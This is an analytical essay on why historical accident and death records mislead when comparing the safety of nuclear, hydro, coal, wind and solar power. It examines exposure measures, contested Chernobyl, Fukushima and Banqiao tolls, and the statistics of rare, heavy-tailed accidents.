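# Why historical track records alone are a poor basis for comparing the safety of energy technologies

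## What a safety record is and what it is used to prove

The safety record of an energy technology is the number of accidents and deaths it has caused so far, relative to how much people have used it. Safety records matter in arguments over which power plants to build or close, and these arguments are sharpest over nuclear power. Nuclear power kills few people in an ordinary year, but two accidents, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, released large amounts of radioactive material.

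Supporters of nuclear power usually count deaths per unit of electricity. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* attributes 2,747 deaths to commercial reactors between 1965 and 2021, all from Chernobyl and Fukushima, and divides them by the electricity reactors worldwide produced in those years. The result is about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours), 99.8% below the figure for coal. On this measure, wind and solar are "just as safe". *What are the effects of nuclear accidents?* (2021), published by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, goes further, ranking nuclear power as the safest energy source in use anywhere.

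Opponents start from the same two accidents. Jacobson, a Stanford engineer who wants the world to run on wind, water and sunlight, estimates in *Evaluation of Nuclear Power as a Proposed Solution to Air Pollution* (2024) that about 1.5% of all the reactors ever operated have had a partial or significant meltdown. He calls that a high risk and describes the supposedly safer new designs as "generally untested". *The false promise of nuclear power* (Landrigan and Lundberg, July 2026), a letter to the medical journal *The Lancet*, objects to a news report that had called reactor hazards "extremely small" and argues that no other energy source has the same potential for catastrophe.

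Supporters and opponents of nuclear power both argue from its safety record, and they mostly agree about which reactors melted down. They disagree about what to count, what to divide it by, and how well the resulting rate predicts safety over the next forty years.

### Exposure, and what counts as an accident

A count of accidents means little without the amount of use behind it, which statisticians call exposure. For electricity, the usual unit of exposure is the terawatt-hour, and dividing deaths by terawatt-hours gives a death rate. For reactor accidents, the usual unit is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. The roughly 440 reactors that Jacobson lists as active in 2024 add about 440 reactor-years to the world total each year. Jacobson's 1.5% instead divides by the number of reactors, so a reactor that ran for forty years counts the same as one that closed after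 five.

What counts as a severe nuclear accident depends on how a reactor produces heat, which it does by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pushing control rods into the core, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat, and operators cannot turn it off. A gas-fired plant has no equivalent and cools once its fuel is cut off. The training text *Decay Heat* puts a reactor's decay heat at roughly 7% of the earlier power level just after shutdown, so a reactor that had been running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70. Touran (2011) adds that the figure drops below 1% within a day, but that 1% of a large plant's full heat output is still 30 megawatts. Water therefore has to keep carrying heat away from the fuel long after shutdown. In most plants that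 takes pumps, electricity to drive them, and a river, sea or cooling tower to receive the heat. If the flow stops for long enough, the water boils off and the uncovered fuel overheats.

Core damage occurs when a reactor's cooling fails for too long. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a set of answers written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines it as fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it escaped the plant. The core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania reached that state about two hours into the 1979 accident, and the core of Unit 1 at Fukushima reached it after about four. Melting starts later than the first damage (about 40 minutes later at Three Mile Island), but many analysts treat the two as one event because they happen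 so close together.

Radioactive material does not always escape when a reactor core is wrecked, because most reactors sit inside a containment, a strong sealed structure that can hold it. Specialists call an accident a "large release" if much of the material gets out, but they have no common threshold. Finland and Canada set theirs at 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 (the becquerel is a unit of radioactivity), and the United Kingdom at 200. Chernobyl and Fukushima were far above these thresholds, and Three Mile Island was far below. Siu and colleagues list about 85,000 terabecquerels of caesium for Chernobyl and 11,000 for Fukushima. For Three Mile Island they list about half a terabecquerel of a different substance, iodine-131, compared with 1.2 million at Chernobyl.

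These definitions explain much of the disagreement over how many nuclear accidents there have been. The World Nuclear Association counts large releases, which gives two major accidents. Jacobson counts meltdowns, including partial ones, so he adds Three Mile Island and a 1980 accident at Saint-Laurent in France, and counts three reactors at Fukushima separately.

### Three uses of a record

People use a safety record to describe the past, to predict how safely existing plants will run, and to predict the safety of new designs. They easily shift from one use to another. Jacobson opens by asking whether to build new reactors and whether to keep aged ones open, then uses the same 1.5% figure for both questions, though they concern different reactors. Our World in Data starts with past deaths and concludes that choosing between nuclear and renewables matters less than leaving fossil fuels behind,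 which is advice about plants that mostly do not exist yet.

Using a safety record only to describe what happened requires the fewest assumptions, but people must still agree on which deaths the technology caused. For Chernobyl, the World Nuclear Association gives 46 deaths so far. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* puts the confirmed toll below 100 and gives a best guess of 300 to 500 for the true toll. The disagreement is much larger for plants that never had an accident. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Proximity to nuclear power plants associated with increased cancer mortality* reports a study that attributes roughly 115,000 US cancer deaths to living near a nuclear plant, and Landrigan and Lundberg cite the same number in their letter. If reactors caused those deaths, the rate would be more than one death per terawatt-hour, even when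 divided by all the nuclear electricity produced worldwide from 1965 to 2021, which is around forty times Our World in Data's rate.

However, the Harvard result is an association across counties. The researchers adjusted for income, smoking and several other differences, but they compared counties by their proximity to plants and did not measure the radiation anyone received. Something else about those counties could explain the result. Because the question is about past events, better evidence could in principle settle it.

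Predicting how today's plants will behave takes a further assumption, that accidents and deaths will continue at their past rate, and writers often make it without saying so. Our World in Data imagines "Euroville", a European town of 150,000 people, and calculates from past deaths that if nuclear power supplied all its electricity, one resident would die every 33 years. Jacobson begins with the share of reactors that have melted down and a few paragraphs later refers to "the 1.5 percent risk".

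Siu and colleagues name the assumption that makes this step legitimate: the plants must be "exchangeable". Every plant in the group has to have the same design and run under the same conditions, over the whole period that the count covers. They argue that real plants fail this test for two reasons:

- Plants differ from one another. Among US boiling water reactors alone, the calculated core damage frequency (the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year) runs from about 4 in a million to 80 in a million, a factor of twenty.
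- Plants change. Owners make retrofits, meaning safety improvements to a plant already built, sometimes after an accident elsewhere and sometimes because an analysis turned up a weakness. Studies from the mid-1990s implied a yearly chance of about 1% that some reactor in a US fleet of a hundred would suffer core damage. By 2016 the figure for the operating fleet was about half that, partly because of changes to the plants and partly because of better modelling.

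The NRC had a stake in this argument, because it began the project to answer critics who had pointed out after Fukushima that calculated accident frequencies were well below what the world's accident count suggested. The point about exchangeability still holds, and it is awkward for both sides. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) warns against reading too much into Chernobyl, because few countries use its Soviet reactor type, the RBMK. That seems right to me on engineering grounds, since the Chernobyl reactor also lacked a containment, as a lecturer notes in an MIT OpenCourseWare course.

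Analysts who exclude Chernobyl from the accident count must also exclude all operating years of RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, including those without accidents. They must then ask which of the remaining reactor-years came from plants like the one being assessed.

A new design has no record of its own, so predicting its safety means assuming that whatever made older plants safe or dangerous carries over, or that someone knows how the differences change the risk. The industry sorts reactors into Generations I (early prototypes), II (most plants now running), III and III+ (recent large plants) and IV (advanced designs). Many of the advanced designs differ greatly from current plants. The NRC's *Glossary* describes reactors cooled by inert gas, molten salt or liquid metal, some with radically different fuel. A plant with no water in its core cannot lose its cooling by boiling that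 water away, so part of the existing record does not apply to it. It may also fail in ways that water-cooled plants never could. Jacobson is right that there is little service experience with such designs, but that is no more evidence of danger than of safety.

### Failures, flaws and triggers

Suppose a homeowner on low ground installs an electric pump to keep the basement dry and runs it off the mains. The storms that flood basements also bring down power lines, so this setup has a design flaw, a property that will cause a failure under some conditions. For twenty years the rain is moderate and the pump keeps the basement dry. Then one storm floods the street and cuts the power on the same night, and the basement floods. The storm is the trigger and the flooded basement is the observed failure, but the flaw had been there since the pump was installed. The twenty dry years showed that the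 pump could handle moderate rain, but gave very little evidence of what would happen in a power cut.

After the flood, the owner buys a backup battery for the pump. The flood stays in the house's record, although the same storm would now leave the basement dry. Across town, where the storm did not reach, an identical pump runs only on mains power and has never failed. A buyer who compared only the two records would choose the second house, even though it is now the one more likely to flood.

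Power plants raise the same problem, with fewer events to count. Severe accidents are rare, so luck strongly affects the total. A technology with no severe accident may be safe or may just have been lucky so far, and one that had an accident early may look worse than it will after a century of use. Accident data are extremely scarce for new reactors. Siu and colleagues report calculated core damage frequencies for new designs of at most about 2 per million reactor-years. If that figure is right, a fleet of 440 such reactors would have to run for more than a thousand years before we should expect one core damage accident.

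Design changes can also make a safety record misleading in either direction. An old accident counts against plants whose owners have since fixed its cause, so the record overstates their risk. But good years at familiar plants can give people unwarranted confidence in a new design, and a modification can introduce a flaw that the original lacked.

A plant may also have flaws that nothing has triggered yet. Until they cause a failure, these flaws can only make the record overstate the plant's safety. Once a flaw has caused a failure and engineers have removed it, the record understates the plant's safety, as it did for the house with the battery.

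Hidden flaws can sometimes be detected through precursors, which are events that go part of the way towards a severe accident and then stop. Tables of deaths leave these events out because nobody died. Blandford and May, in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, judge that nuclear power has the better record over fifty years, for both day-to-day harm and major accidents. They also find that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all had precursors, although often in another country. Reviewers usually drew specific and useful lessons from these earlier events, but plant owners and regulators often did not act on them. They were more willing to adopt better operating procedures, which also made plants run more efficiently, than to spend money immediately on protection, such as stronger flood defences, against an uncertain disaster.

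## Death rates per unit of electricity

The best-known table of energy death rates comes from Our World in Data, an online publication at the University of Oxford. Its rates for fossil fuels and biomass come from Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), a paper in *The Lancet* on power generation in Europe. Its rates for wind and solar come from Sovacool, Andersen and colleagues' *Balancing safety with sustainability* (2016), which covers accidents from 1990 to 2013. Our World in Data calculated the rates for nuclear power and hydropower itself, dividing deaths by worldwide output for 1965 to 2021.

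| Energy source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brown coal | 32.7 | European plants, accidents and air pollution |
| Coal | 24.6 | same |
| Oil | 18.4 | same |
| Biomass | 4.6 | same |
| Gas | 2.8 | same |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | accidents worldwide, 1965–2021 |
| Wind | 0.04 | accident database, 1990–2013 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima, over world output 1965–2021 |
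| Solar | 0.02 | accident database, 1990–2013 |

The mixture of methods has little effect on the large rates at the top of the table, but it matters at the bottom, where a hundredth of a death separates one source from the next. Our World in Data's download page, *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020), lists every rate under 2021, but the wind and solar rates stop at 2013 because nobody has extended the database since. Sovacool and colleagues counted any unintended event at an energy facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, and they searched only reports that were in English or had an English translation. One of their solar accidents is a water tank that burst during a construction test at a solar factory, and it is unclear whether that should count against solar power.

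The compilers also kept Markandya and Wilkinson's rates for fossil fuels but dropped their rate for nuclear power, 0.074 deaths per terawatt-hour. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen attribute about a quarter of the deaths they calculate from that rate to occupational accidents, or nearly 0.02 deaths per terawatt-hour. The table's nuclear row includes no such deaths, while the wind and solar rows include deaths from helicopter collisions with turbines and from fires during installation. Adding the missing 0.02 makes the death rate for nuclear power slightly higher than the rate for wind instead of slightly lower.

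### The dead of Chernobyl

Our World in Data counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl. Thirty people died in the explosion or from acute radiation sickness in the following weeks. Another 19 survived the sickness but had died by 2006, some from causes such as tuberculosis or an injury, and Our World in Data includes all 19 to be conservative. The other 384 are thyroid cancer deaths, most of them projected.

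The projection starts with children who drank milk from cows grazing on contaminated pasture. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that reviews radiation science, counted 19,233 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people in the affected regions who were under 18 at the time of the accident. It attributed about a quarter of these, or about 4,800, to radiation. Thyroid cancer has a good prognosis, so Our World in Data assumed that between 2% and 8% of these patients would die of it, and cautiously used the upper figure in the table. By 2005, 15 deaths had been recorded. About 85% of the Chernobyl toll in the table is therefore a forecast.

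The figure of 433 excludes cancers in the wider population, and including them gives much larger tolls. In 2005, the World Health Organization estimated 4,000 deaths, while other reports of the time ranged from 16,000 to 60,000. *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2010) gives a range of 9,000 to 33,000 over seventy years. This intergovernmental agency exists partly to help its members develop nuclear power, so nobody can dismiss its upper figure as the work of opponents.

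These larger tolls depend on the linear no-threshold assumption, which is that the extra cancer risk from radiation stays proportional to the dose, however small the dose is. A thousandth of the dose would then carry a thousandth of the risk, and no dose would be entirely harmless. Researchers can measure the extra cancers among people who received a lot of radiation, but at low doses the extra risk is too small to distinguish from the ordinary cancer rate.

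Analysts who accept this can calculate a death toll by adding up everybody's dose, measured in sieverts, and multiplying the total by a fixed risk. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency puts the worldwide total from Chernobyl at 600,000 person-sieverts. Its upper estimate of 33,000 deaths therefore implies 55 deaths per thousand person-sieverts, whether a thousand people receive one sievert each or a million people receive a thousandth of a sievert each. Most of Chernobyl's dose was spread thinly over many people, so the toll falls to 9,000 when analysts ignore doses below a cut-off.

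The same multiplication gives about 50 million deaths from natural background radiation over the same seventy years, 1,500 times as many as from Chernobyl. Researchers can't check either number by counting deaths, because cancer from all causes is so much more common.

Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) gives two reasons for leaving these deaths out: UNSCEAR expects no health effects in the general population, and a study of Ukraine found that cancer rates were no higher closer to the site. The article infers from this that radiation does no harm below some level. I don't think the Ukrainian evidence can support that. If the linear assumption were true, the extra cancers would be spread over so many people that most surveys would miss them, so we would expect roughly the same findings whether or not it is true. Entering either zero or 33,000 in the table therefore requires a judgement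 about low doses.

The publication has revised its own estimate of the Chernobyl death toll. Boing Boing's *Nuclear energy is the safest major energy source* (2017) quotes the publication's text from that year, which put the toll in the "tens of thousands". The present figure is lower by a factor of at least twenty. Bryn Mawr College's *Conflicting Casualties*, which compiled published estimates, suggests that a government's ties to nuclear power probably influence the figures too.

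### Fukushima and the evacuation

Fukushima accounts for 84% of the deaths in the nuclear row. The Japanese government attributes one of these deaths to radiation, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. The other 2,313 people died from the effects of the evacuation. More than 160,000 people left the area within weeks, including some very frail people from hospitals and care homes, and many went to overcrowded gyms and public halls. Gapminder's *Fear of nuclear* cites a finding that 61 very old and critically ill people died during the hasty evacuation. Most of the deaths came later, from stress and disrupted care. The official count of evacuation deaths rose from 573 a year after the accident to 2,313 by September 2020.

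The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials* reports no casualties at Fukushima, which is true only if evacuation deaths are excluded. A measure of the accident's total harm should include them, since nobody would have evacuated the plant's neighbours if it had kept working. But officials had to distinguish these deaths from those caused by the earthquake and tsunami, which had wrecked the same region, and they cannot have done so precisely.

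Evacuation deaths are also a poor measure of reactor safety. A government that had moved fewer frail people would have recorded fewer deaths from the same meltdowns, though perhaps some extra cancers. Nobody knows how many people would have died with no evacuation. A future accident could therefore have a very different death toll because of what officials had learned about evacuating hospitals. The Chernobyl figure excludes evacuation deaths, although the Soviet authorities also evacuated the towns around the plant.

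Here is what each way of counting does to the rate, with the electricity held at 96,876 terawatt-hours:

| Deaths counted | Total | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 46 at Chernobyl, none at Fukushima | 46 | 0.0005 |
| 433 at Chernobyl, 1 at Fukushima (no evacuation deaths) | 434 | 0.004 |
| 433 at Chernobyl, 2,314 at Fukushima (as published) | 2,747 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 at Chernobyl, 2,314 at Fukushima | 6,314 | 0.07 |
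| 9,000 at Chernobyl, 2,314 at Fukushima | 11,314 | 0.12 |
| 33,000 at Chernobyl, 2,314 at Fukushima | 35,314 | 0.36 |

The highest rate is more than 700 times the lowest, so most of the smaller adjustments that people argue about barely affect the comparison. For example, Our World in Data leaves out accidents at military sites, including the 1957 disaster at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, which killed an estimated 200 people. Including them would still give nuclear power a rate of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour.

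### One dam

Hydropower's rate depends even more on a single event, the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in Henan, China. Our World in Data attributes 171,000 deaths to it, out of about 176,000 from all hydropower accidents between 1965 and 2021. The full total, divided by 138,175 terawatt-hours of electricity, gives a rate of 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour. Without Banqiao, the rate is 0.04, the same as wind.

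Losses like these are heavy-tailed: one or a few events make up most of the total, so the average is a poor guide to a typical accident. In the database of Sovacool and colleagues, which covers 686 accidents across eight low-carbon technologies from 1950 to 2014, the mean death toll was 267 per accident, but the median was zero. Hydropower accounts for 97.2% of the deaths.

The death toll at Banqiao is uncertain. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency puts it at about 30,000, based on a Swiss accident database that counts only immediate deaths. The agency's text gives 29,924 deaths for Banqiao alone, but its table gives the same number for ten dam accidents combined. According to the World Nuclear Association, the figure of 171,000 is an official estimate that includes both direct and indirect deaths. The indirect deaths came from the epidemics and famine that followed the flood.

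That difference in definition probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Generation Atomic's *What About Chernobyl?* estimates that about 100,000 people drowned and that at least as many died afterwards. If so, the drownings alone are more than three times the lower toll. Generation Atomic campaigns for nuclear power and isn't a strong source on Chinese dams, but it attributes the confusion to the Chinese government, which suppressed information about the disaster and declassified the documents only after thirty years. I wouldn't rely much on any of these numbers.

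Assuming 30,000 deaths at Banqiao lowers hydropower's rate from 1.3 to about 0.25. This is lower than the highest nuclear figure in the table above but much higher than the published nuclear figure, so whether dams or reactors have killed more people per unit of electricity depends on which death tolls one uses.

It would help to count the same kinds of deaths for hydropower and nuclear power. If only immediate deaths count, hydropower's rate is about 0.25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power's, based on 30 deaths, is about 0.0003. If delayed and indirect deaths also count, hydropower's rate is 1.3 and nuclear power's is between 0.03 and 0.36. Nuclear power has the lower rate either way, though by very different margins. The World Nuclear Association doesn't count deaths consistently. In one passage it counts 171,000 direct and indirect deaths from Banqiao but none from Fukushima, and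 on that basis calls hydropower the deadliest source for accidents.

### Coal kills in normal operation

The case for using death rates is strongest for coal. Almost all of coal's deaths come from air pollution, which plants emit whenever they run, even without an accident. According to Our World in Data's *Hypothetical number of deaths from energy production* (2026), chronic effects account for 88% to 99% of the deaths in Markandya and Wilkinson's figures. A country can therefore observe most of the harm from a year of burning coal in that year, even if some of the deaths come later, but it learns relatively little about reactor accidents from a year without one.

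Death certificates don't list coal pollution as a cause, so researchers have to estimate the deaths it causes. They estimate what a plant emits, model where the wind carries it, and apply a known relationship between pollution and death rates to the extra pollution people breathe. Markandya and Wilkinson's results are therefore imprecise. Their 95% range, which Kharecha and Hansen reproduce, extends about a factor of four in each direction from the central estimate. For coal (averaged with brown coal), it runs from 7 to 114 deaths per terawatt-hour.

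The best recent study, *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation* (Henneman, Choirat and colleagues, 2023), modelled the fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide emitted by 480 coal plants. It compared exposure in each postal code with the death records of Americans aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Each extra microgram of coal particles per cubic metre of air was associated with a death rate just over 1% higher, about twice the effect that earlier work had found for fine particles in general. This amounts to 460,000 deaths from 1999 to 2020.

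The total depends heavily on the method. Applying the standard risk figures for fine particles to the same exposures gives 200,000 to 240,000 deaths, while adjusting the exposures to match measurements at rural monitors gives 790,000. Henneman and colleagues also acknowledge that unmeasured differences between places could explain part of the association. But they found that death rates fell more in areas where coal pollution fell more, which fixed differences between places cannot explain. This is better evidence than the Harvard study of cancer near nuclear plants provides.

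Coal's death rate also depends on a plant's equipment. By this model's estimates, the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania caused about 640 deaths a year before 2008 and about 80 a year after its owners installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Annual deaths from all US coal plants fell from an average of more than 43,000 between 1999 and 2007 to 1,600 in 2020, as plants installed scrubbers or closed. US coal plants generated roughly 770 terawatt-hours in 2020, so the rate was about 2 deaths per terawatt-hour, a twelfth of the figure in Our World in Data's table.

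That is probably too low, because it leaves out everyone under 65 and Henneman and colleagues say their model may exaggerate the decline. The Clean Air Task Force, a US campaign group, puts the current toll at more than 6,600 deaths a year from soot and smog (CATF, 2026). Still, someone deciding whether to close a modern American coal plant shouldn't use a rate that Markandya and Wilkinson calculated for Europe before 2007. Past pollution, like an old accident, overstates the danger of a plant that has since been retrofitted.

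Elsewhere the error is mostly in the opposite direction. Kharecha and Hansen give 77 deaths per terawatt-hour for Chinese coal plants that met national standards. China introduced strict emission limits in 2012, and *Global site-specific health impacts of fossil energy* (2023) reports that emissions from Chinese plants have fallen substantially since then, though dense population and stagnant winter air keep the health damage high. The situation is now worse in India and Indonesia, where exhaust treatment at many plants is far behind international standards.

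Our World in Data suspects that its death rates for fossil fuels are much too low for the world as a whole. Multiplied by global output in 2021, they give 280,000 deaths a year. Using newer estimates of all deaths from air pollution, about 12% of which come from electricity, Our World in Data gets 1.1 to 2.55 million. That would put coal at 93 to 224 deaths per terawatt-hour. The calculation is rough, and the underlying estimates differ. Two that Our World in Data cites put annual deaths from all fossil fuel pollution at 3.6 million and 8.7 million, while *Health impact assessment of PM2.5 from uncovered coal trains* (2024) cites a third estimate of about five million. But all of them imply a higher rate than the one in the table.

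### Does coal's gap survive?

One objection to the comparison is that it treats small doses of soot and radiation differently. Nuc Eng's *The Risk of Coal Production*, an engineer's reference page, traces Markandya and Wilkinson's coal rates to a European project called ExternE, which assumed that fine particles have no safe level. Anyone who uses those rates but rejects the equivalent linear no-threshold assumption for radiation is therefore applying a stricter rule to coal than to nuclear power. There may be good reasons to do so, since Henneman and colleagues could detect coal's effect in death records and nobody has done the same for Chernobyl's thinly spread dose. If no level of either is assumed to be safe, the death rates are 24.6 for coal and 0.36 for nuclear, so coal's is still almost seventy times as high.

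Another objection is that pollution mostly kills old people, while someone who falls off a roof installing solar panels might have lived another forty years. For this reason, some researchers count years of life lost. *Environmental Burden of Disease* (2023) attributes about 14,000 lost years to fine particles from German coal and lignite plants in 2015. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cites an estimate that particles caused 960,000 deaths and 9.6 million lost years of life worldwide in 2000, or ten years per death. If each coal death took ten years of life and each wind power death took forty, coal would be about 150 times as harmful as wind by years lost, compared with about 600 times by deaths.

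Coal has a higher death rate than the low-carbon sources in all of these comparisons, though the size of the gap varies enormously. The smallest gap I can find is between American coal in 2020, at about 2 deaths per terawatt-hour excluding everyone under 65, and hydropower with the full toll from Banqiao, at 1.3. The gap between coal and nuclear power would also narrow if reactors had really caused the cancer deaths in the Harvard study.

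Gas is harder to rank. Its published death rate is 2.8, with a range of 0.7 to 11.2, so its true rate could be lower than hydropower's 1.3. Even at 0.7, gas has a higher death rate than nuclear power, wind and solar.

### The order among low-carbon sources

The ranking of nuclear power, wind, solar and hydropower depends on choices about which reasonable people disagree. Depending on those choices, nuclear power can be the safest of the four by a wide margin, about as safe as wind and solar, or more dangerous than hydropower. The differences in the published table are also tiny compared with the uncertainty in the rates. Wind is at 0.04 deaths per terawatt-hour and solar at 0.02, and both rates come from a search of news reports and academic databases that may have missed accidents in much of the world.

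Our World in Data calls comparisons at the bottom of its table "misguided" because the uncertainties probably overlap. People who quote the table are often less careful. Boing Boing called nuclear power the safest major energy source in a 2017 headline, but the dataset that Our World in Data had taken from Markandya and Wilkinson that May covered only coal, brown coal, oil, gas, biomass and nuclear power, not wind, solar or hydropower.

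The choice of years matters as much as the choice of which deaths to count. Sovacool and colleagues published a hydropower rate for 1990 to 2013, but Our World in Data replaced it with its own because that period missed some very large accidents. This was sensible, since excluding Banqiao, the worst dam failure on record, would have made hydropower look too safe. But the wind and solar rates still cover only 1990 to 2013. If Our World in Data had used those years for hydropower and nuclear too, it would have excluded both Banqiao and Chernobyl, and nearly all the nuclear deaths would have come from the evacuation at Fukushima.

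## What few accidents, or none, can show

The choice of years matters so much because severe accidents are rare. The same plants, with the same flaws, could have two disasters in forty years or none, depending on when the triggers occurred. The observed accident rate can therefore be far from the underlying rate, which is the average over an extremely long time if those plants ran unchanged. Anyone deciding about the next forty years needs the underlying rate. Nobody can observe it, but a short formula gives the chance that a given underlying rate would have produced the record we have.

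### The chance of a clean record

Suppose every reactor has the same small chance of an accident in every hour it runs, and one accident makes another neither more nor less likely. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, starts from these assumptions, which lead to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If λ is the underlying rate per reactor-year and T is the exposure in reactor-years, the chance of exactly n accidents is

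P(n) = (λT)ⁿ × e^(−λT) / n!

Here e is the constant 2.718 (rounded), n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with 0! equal to 1, and λT is the average number of accidents expected. For example, at a rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, a fleet would average two accidents in 2,000 reactor-years. But the formula gives a 14% chance of no accident at all and a 32% chance of three or more, so identical fleets can easily have very different records.

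For a record with no accidents, n is zero and the formula reduces to e^(−λT). If the exposure is divided into N short, equal slices, each has an accident chance of λT/N. The chance of getting through all of them without an accident is then (1 − λT/N)^N, which approaches e^(−λT) as the slices get shorter.

The same expression shows how high the underlying rate could be after a clean record. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so the highest rate not rejected is about 3/T. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. After 100 reactor-years without an accident, the bound is 3 accidents per 100 reactor-years. Every lower rate, down to zero, fits a clean record even better, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate.

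### India's 394 reactor-years

In 2011, India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's nuclear plants over 335 reactor-years "impeccable". Raju tests such a claim with a slightly later figure, 394 reactor-years without a major accident. If Indian reactors had an average of one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the expected number over that period would be 0.394, and the chance of having none would be e^(−0.394), or 67%. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate of 3/394, or about one accident per 130 reactor-years.

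India had 25 reactors operating in January 2026, according to the Japanese industry forum JAIF's *Present Status of Nuclear Power Plants in the World* (2026). A fleet of that size would have a major accident every 40 years on average if the rate were one per 1,000 reactor-years, and about every five years if it were one per 130. To bring the bound down to one per 1,000, the 25 reactors would need to run for 120 years without a major accident.

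Raju also calculates that, if every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the Indian record would justify only 33% confidence that the true rate is below one per 1,000, and about 10% that it is below one per 3,700. The starting assumption is debatable, and an engineer who has studied the plants might reasonably be more confident, but little of that extra confidence would come from the clean record.

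Several other countries had similar records at the end of 2012. The exposures below are Raju's, and the other columns follow from the formulas above.

| Country | Reactor-years without a major accident | Chance of this record at one accident per 1,000 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 141 | 87% | one per 47 |
| Belgium | 254 | 78% | one per 85 |
| India | 394 | 67% | one per 131 |
| South Korea | 404 | 67% | one per 135 |
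| Canada | 634 | 53% | one per 211 |

China's row has aged the most, since its 58 reactors now add 141 reactor-years every two and a half years.

Nuclear engineers, like politicians, have read too much into short accident-free records. Four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the 1975 Rasmussen report, which began the systematic calculation of reactor accident risk, called it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years had passed without fuel melting. The report estimated one core damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of 200 reactor-years without an accident was 99%, but it was still 82% at a rate of one per 1,000, so the clean record was almost no evidence for the lower rate.

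### How long a demonstration would take

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that guidelines require new plants to have a core damage frequency of no more than one per 100,000 reactor-years. Demonstrating this from accident records alone would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Age Distribution* table listed 417 reactors in operation in July 2026. A fleet of that size would have to run for about 720 years without an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that the accident rate is below one per 100,000 reactor-years. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* uses a broader count of 443 operable reactors, which would shorten this to just under 680 years. By the IAEA's count, all the reactors in history had run for a total of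 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026. Even if none of them had ever had an accident, that record would only show a rate below about one per 6,850 reactor-years.

A design that just met the standard, with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, would also have only a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. A design with a true rate of one in a million would have a 74% chance. A single accident would raise the exposure needed to about 474,000 reactor-years, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74, but it wouldn't prove that the design was below standard.

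Raju reports that the American manufacturer Westinghouse has calculated a core damage frequency of about one per 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000 reactor. Demonstrating that rate from experience would take nearly 6 million reactor-years, or about 14,000 years of operation by today's fleet.

Once accidents have happened, the record also sets a lower limit on the rate, but the two limits are far apart when accidents are few. With one accident, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than 200 to 1. With five accidents the range narrows to about 7 to 1, and with a hundred to 1.5 to 1. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents at commercial reactors and give a 95% range of about 10 to 1. This uncertainty is rarely a problem in studies of car crashes, which have thousands of events to count.

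### A deadlier technology with a cleaner record

All of this concerns how often accidents happen. Estimating deaths is harder, because accidents also differ enormously in size.

Suppose two hypothetical technologies produce the same amount of electricity. Technology A kills 50 people every decade in a steady series of small accidents. Technology B kills nobody in 99 decades out of 100 and 10,000 people in the remaining one. B averages 100 deaths per decade, so in the long run it is twice as deadly as A.

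After fifty years, A has killed 250 people. B has probably killed nobody, because the chance of five decades without a disaster is 0.99^5, or about 95%. Anyone who ranks the two by their records will then call B safer. In the other 5% of cases, B has had at least one disaster, and its record shows at least 2,000 deaths per decade. Either way, the record is far from B's true average of 100 deaths per decade.

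Waiting longer doesn't help on any useful timescale. For almost 690 years, B is more likely than not to have had no disaster, and the chance that it has had at least one reaches 95% only after about 3,000 years.

An upper bound offers some protection against being misled by B's record. After five clean decades, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 45% per decade, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of seeing five clean decades in a row. (With so few trials, 3/T is too rough.) But this only limits how often disasters happen. Five clean decades don't show whether a disaster would kill a hundred people or ten thousand, and the average depends on both the frequency of disasters and the number of people they kill.

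B is an extreme case of heavy-tailed losses, which the Banqiao dam failure has already illustrated. Usually accidents come in many sizes, with the larger ones rarer. Suppose an industry has the following pattern:

- an accident that kills 10 people, once a year on average
- an accident that kills 100, once in ten years
- an accident that kills 1,000, once in a hundred years
- an accident that kills 10,000, once in a thousand years

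Each size of accident adds an average of 10 deaths a year, so the true total is 40 a year. But a fifty-year record has a 58% chance of containing no accidents of the two largest sizes, in which case it will show about 20 deaths a year. Such a record would still contain around 55 accidents, so it would seem to have plenty of data.

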